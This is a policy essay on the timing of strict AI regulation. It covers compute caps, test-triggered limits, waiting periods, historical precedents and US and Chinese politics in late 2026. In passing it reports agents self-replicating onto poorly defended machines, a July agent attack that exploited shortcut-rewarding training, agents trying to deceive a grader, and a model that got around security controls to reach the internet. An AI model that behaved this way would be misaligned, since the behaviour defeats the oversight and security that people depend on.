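Strict early regulation means binding limits that take effect before anyone has demonstrated the dangerous ability they are meant to prevent. A training cap or a construction freeze has costs from the day it takes effect, whereas countries can plan for an emergency shutdown without restricting anyone in the meantime. Whether a limit counts as early depends on the danger. A cap adopted in December 2026 would be early for disempowerment, which no AI system has come close to achieving, but late for self-replication, since agents have already copied open-weight models onto poorly defended machines in tests.

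In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

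AI fits the description well. In 2023, a rule covering a handful of companies would have reached nearly all the most capable models, but nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack. By late 2026, investigators had transcripts of such an attack, but people had also downloaded capable open-weight models, and Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

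Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. That seems to favour an early cap, since a legislature can repeal a law but a developer cannot take back published model weights. But laws can also become hard to change once an agency, a treaty or a group of protected companies depends on them.

### The case for acting early

A government that bans a model after its weights are released can punish people for running it but cannot recover every copy. A limit on training prevents the model from being built. Opponents can reply that a government could control the release of weights without limiting training. This is a good answer only if the developer can stop thieves, and the model itself, from copying the weights out.

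Inspection also takes years to build. Under the version of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga proposed, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a tracking mechanism for exported chips, and older chips would stay in use long after that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A tracking requirement passed in December 2026 might not apply until December 2027. His forecast is one executive's judgement, but a government that waited for such an attack before ordering the tracking would have it at least a year too late.

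Governments could build inspection systems now and decide on a cap later. Amodei wrote in June that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He no longer considered these enough. Officials can use a register to locate a large cluster, but they would still need legal authority to stop a training run there.

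The most serious argument for acting early is that the first major loss of control could be permanent, leaving nobody able to apply its lessons. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines applied the lessons to later flights. The July attack, however, was a serious failure that the companies could contain and repair, and more failures of that size may come before an irreversible one. The disagreement is largely about whether AI will improve gradually enough for repairable failures to come first. Chan and colleagues' estimates of how fast automated research might accelerate are too uncertain to settle it.

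Thorstad writes that policymakers' unprecedented concern about existential risk needs "a correspondingly strong argument", which he thinks it lacks. In his view, the two leading arguments, from power-seeking and from rapid growth in machine intelligence, both face serious challenges. He adds that doubts about these risks may make it relatively more attractive to work on poverty, global health or climate change.

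However, a precaution can be worthwhile even if the disaster is unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a measure would reduce its probability from 0.1% to 0.05%. The measure would be worth up to $50 billion (0.0005 × $100 trillion). A halt that cost $1 trillion would have to reduce the probability by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile. Thorstad's demand for a strong argument is therefore a weak objection to a chip register, but a strong one to a worldwide halt that might last for decades.

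### The case for waiting

A rule written before a danger appears may limit the wrong thing. In 2023 lawmakers were measuring models by the number of operations used to train them, shortly before developers began to make large gains by letting models reason for longer. The July attack depended on a leaky test environment, credentials left exposed on the internet, and training that had rewarded shortcuts. A compute cap would have fixed none of these, though it might have kept the agents from becoming capable enough to exploit them.

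Proponents of evidence-based AI policy want governments to learn more before imposing strict limits. Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers argued in 2025 that policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce it, for example by making companies disclose more and by protecting outsiders who test their models in good faith. Stephen Casper and two colleagues warned the same year that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Both groups want more disclosure, but disclosure will not resolve the harder case, in which only an actual catastrophe would convince people that an AI system could cause one.

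Strict rules in one country may also move AI development to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. The main one is limiting access to chips, since a Chinese company can hire researchers and copy published methods much more easily than it can replace Nvidia's hardware.

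The same commentary points out that Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Someone whose only objection to a pause is that China would continue should accept one that China observed. Amodei also objects because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely.

Another worry is that limits would give too much power to whoever sets them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's second essay has pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also thought that large companies with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

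Amodei would apply his rules only to the leading companies, which partly answers the complaint about newcomers. A small company would be exempt until it caught up with the leaders, but it would then face the full cost just as it began to compete. The complaint about officials is harder to answer, and it is stronger against strict early rules than against later ones, because when a danger is still hypothetical, outsiders have little evidence to judge whether a regulator is using its power well.

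A cap could also lead to a sudden leap in capability when it ended, if chips and algorithms had kept improving while it was in force. Nobody would have experience with the systems in between. A government could reduce this danger by raising the cap in steps and requiring tests after each one, but that would not work if a court ruling or a new president removed the cap all at once.

Finally, early limits would delay AI's benefits even if the risk turned out not to exist. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and notes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. If he is right, a two-year delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. He nevertheless thinks that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who doubts either the danger or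 the value of that research would reasonably conclude that the delay isn't worthwhile.

### Limits that bind after a failed test

A middle course is to agree on the limits now but apply them only if a model fails a specified test. Developers could continue while the evidence was reassuring, and nobody would have to negotiate the response during an emergency. Amodei's proposed law takes this approach, which he prefers to compute caps, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would block the training or deployment of models that exceeded capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds.

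The plan depends on tests that reliably detect the danger. Suppose five companies each train a dangerous model, and a test catches such a model 80% of the time. The chance that the test misses at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The company and the model might also have reasons to pass. A failed test would set the company back months, and the agents in the July attack spent days trying to deceive a grader that did not exist.

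Several companies adopted voluntary limits, but Anthropic weakened its own in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic therefore removed the commitment while competition was making it harder to keep, which is when such a commitment is needed.

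Yet both leading companies paused parts of their work later in the year. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

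These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes give up time for safety. They are weaker evidence that voluntary triggers work, because the companies were responding to incidents, not to a test result that they had agreed in advance would stop them. Each company also chose what to pause and for how long. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI.

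Anthropic then delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by then. The delay gave competitors time to gain ground. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Google, meanwhile, had released four new Gemini models since mid-October.

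Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, which will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and now argues that only a law can ensure that all companies comply. Anthropic is a good example of why, because it paused soon after abandoning its promise to do so. Its restraint seems to have depended more on its leaders' judgement than on its written policy.

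Outside observers could make such commitments easier to trust. In September Anthropic promised independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Thezvi welcomes the work that followed but writes that the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

A waiting period doesn't depend on a reliable test. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. If a company took 120 days to build each new model and had to stop all that work during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working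 with the previous model.

A government that detected a serious danger would also need a response it could impose quickly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with a temporary, compulsory pause on improving the most capable models, including those used only inside companies, because it is the simplest option. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their compute to run finished models. Inspectors would then only have to check that a cluster was not training anything, without judging whether a particular training method was safe.

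### Four precedents

Governments and scientists have limited dangerous technologies before, at very different stages of their development:

| Precedent | When the limits came | What they restricted | Whether anyone could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA after Asilomar | 1974 to 1976, within four years of the first experiments | Certain experiments, and the precautions for others | Partly, through funders and local safety committees | No known disaster; officials relaxed the rules from 1978 |
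| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970, 25 years after the first bomb | The spread of weapons to more countries | Largely, through inspections of nuclear material | Nine countries have the weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975, after several countries had built weapons | Developing, making and stockpiling the weapons | No, since it has no inspectors | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
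| Montreal Protocol | 1989, after decades of use | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Yes, through trade records and air measurements | Countries phased out about 99% of the chemicals |

The rules on recombinant DNA come closest to strict early regulation. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding.

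The danger proved smaller than many had feared, so the case doesn't show that the rules prevented a disaster. It is better evidence that regulators can start with strict rules and relax them as they learn more. But the halt was short, few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public money. AI companies depend on investors and customers, who have less reason to reward them for stopping.

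The Non-Proliferation Treaty came late but still seems to have helped. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Fewer did, though the treaty was not the only reason, since American security guarantees also gave some allies less reason to build a bomb. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, but at first they mostly checked sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, and a 1997 agreement gave them wider powers in the countries that accepted it.

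The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, from continuing its biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted only in 1992 that the programme had continued. Other countries tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the negotiations collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

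Countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. The treaty began with modest cuts, and governments deepened them as the evidence improved and manufacturers found substitutes. Scientists can measure the chemicals in the air, so cheating is hard to hide. When emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly after 2012, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

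Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that earlier limits always work better. The ban on biological weapons came before genetic engineering made germs easier to modify, and it failed to stop the largest programme. Limits on ozone-destroying chemicals worked even though they came decades after companies began selling the chemicals. Timing seems to matter less than whether outsiders could detect cheating and whether a substitute was available.

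Large training clusters resemble nuclear sites because they need scarce equipment and a lot of power. A small model on a rented server is closer to a biological laboratory, which can do forbidden work in an ordinary building. Ozone-destroying chemicals could be replaced with substitutes, but AI has no obvious equivalent because customers are paying for the capability itself. The precedents therefore make a clearer case for setting up an inspection system early than for imposing a strict cap early.

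### A cap adopted in 2023

Suppose every country had adopted a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and obeyed it. The cap would have been strict even then, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released that March. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the cap in 2026 would have achieved what needed

10²⁵ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

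in 2023. At six times a year, the figure would be 10²⁵ × 6³, or about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers could then have trained models with the equivalent of about 13 or 108 times GPT-4's compute, all within the law.

That looks like a failure, but the fair comparison is with what developers would have done without a cap. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's level, they would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026, or 128 times the cap. Efficiency gains would have helped both groups of developers equally, so the ratio between them would still be 128. With threefold efficiency gains, effective compute grows 12-fold a year without a cap, and the gap amounts to

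ln 128 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 2.0 years

of progress. With sixfold gains it is about 1.5 years. By this rough measure, the best models of 2026 would have been about as capable as those of 2024 or early 2025. In Palisade's replication test, a model from May 2025 rarely produced a working copy, while one from February 2026 usually did. A delay of that length could therefore have postponed the self-replication results and probably the July attack.

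The calculation may overstate how quickly the cap would have weakened, because past efficiency gains came while developers were rapidly adding compute. Developers have also improved small models by training them on the answers of larger models that the cap would have prohibited. If efficiency had only doubled each year, the cap would have allowed the equivalent of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 2026, and developers under the cap would have been about 2.3 years behind those without one.

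Perfect obedience is the least realistic assumption. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced what the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the "first living example of a compute threshold". The threshold only required companies to report, but President Trump still revoked the order within 15 months. If he had instead revoked a real cap that had been in force for three years, companies with enough chips could have increased their training compute 128-fold at once, which would normally take three and a half years. They would probably have bought fewer chips while the cap was in force, so the actual jump would have been smaller.

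The value of the delay also depends on how people would have used it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. On this view, researchers gain most from a delay when models are capable enough to misbehave in informative ways but cannot yet do catastrophic harm.

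This is a good objection to a cap meant to give alignment researchers more time. It would be weaker if governments had used the time to prepare inspections, because engineers could have developed chip registers and location checks no matter how weak the models were. Much of that work was still unfinished in December 2026.

### The political position in December 2026

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked in June for compulsory testing of advanced models and complained that legislation "moves very slowly". In a September essay, he went further and asked companies to slow down. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

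The industry responded unusually quickly. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Employees were also adding pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

President Trump dismissed the calls two days later. According to WLRN, he described the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Their calls may be a sign of worry, since people rarely ask for rules that would ruin them. But the executives may expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more, as Le Pogam suspects. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

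Trump has accepted voluntary measures. In September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, Amodei notes, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about systems that surpass people.

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They expect these limits to change over time. Their proposal is closer to a cap than Amodei's is, but a regulator would need an agreed way to measure intelligence beyond the human level before enforcing it.

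Democrats will control Congress from January, but members still disagree about how a federal law should treat stricter state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing some new duties on AI developers. The version Trahan summarized on 19 November would replace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and disclosure that would also let states go further, and Amodei supports the same principle. The disagreement matters for timing because states such as California and New York have acted while Congress was still debating.

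The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI but not to slow its development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

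Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to a Chinese state media account quoted by Rediff (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). On the same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

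The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A treaty that capped training would require each country to let the other inspect its data centres, which goes far beyond anything they have announced. The incident channel is a much smaller step, but if a rogue agent attacked one country from servers in the other, it could give the two governments a quick way to establish that neither had ordered the attack.
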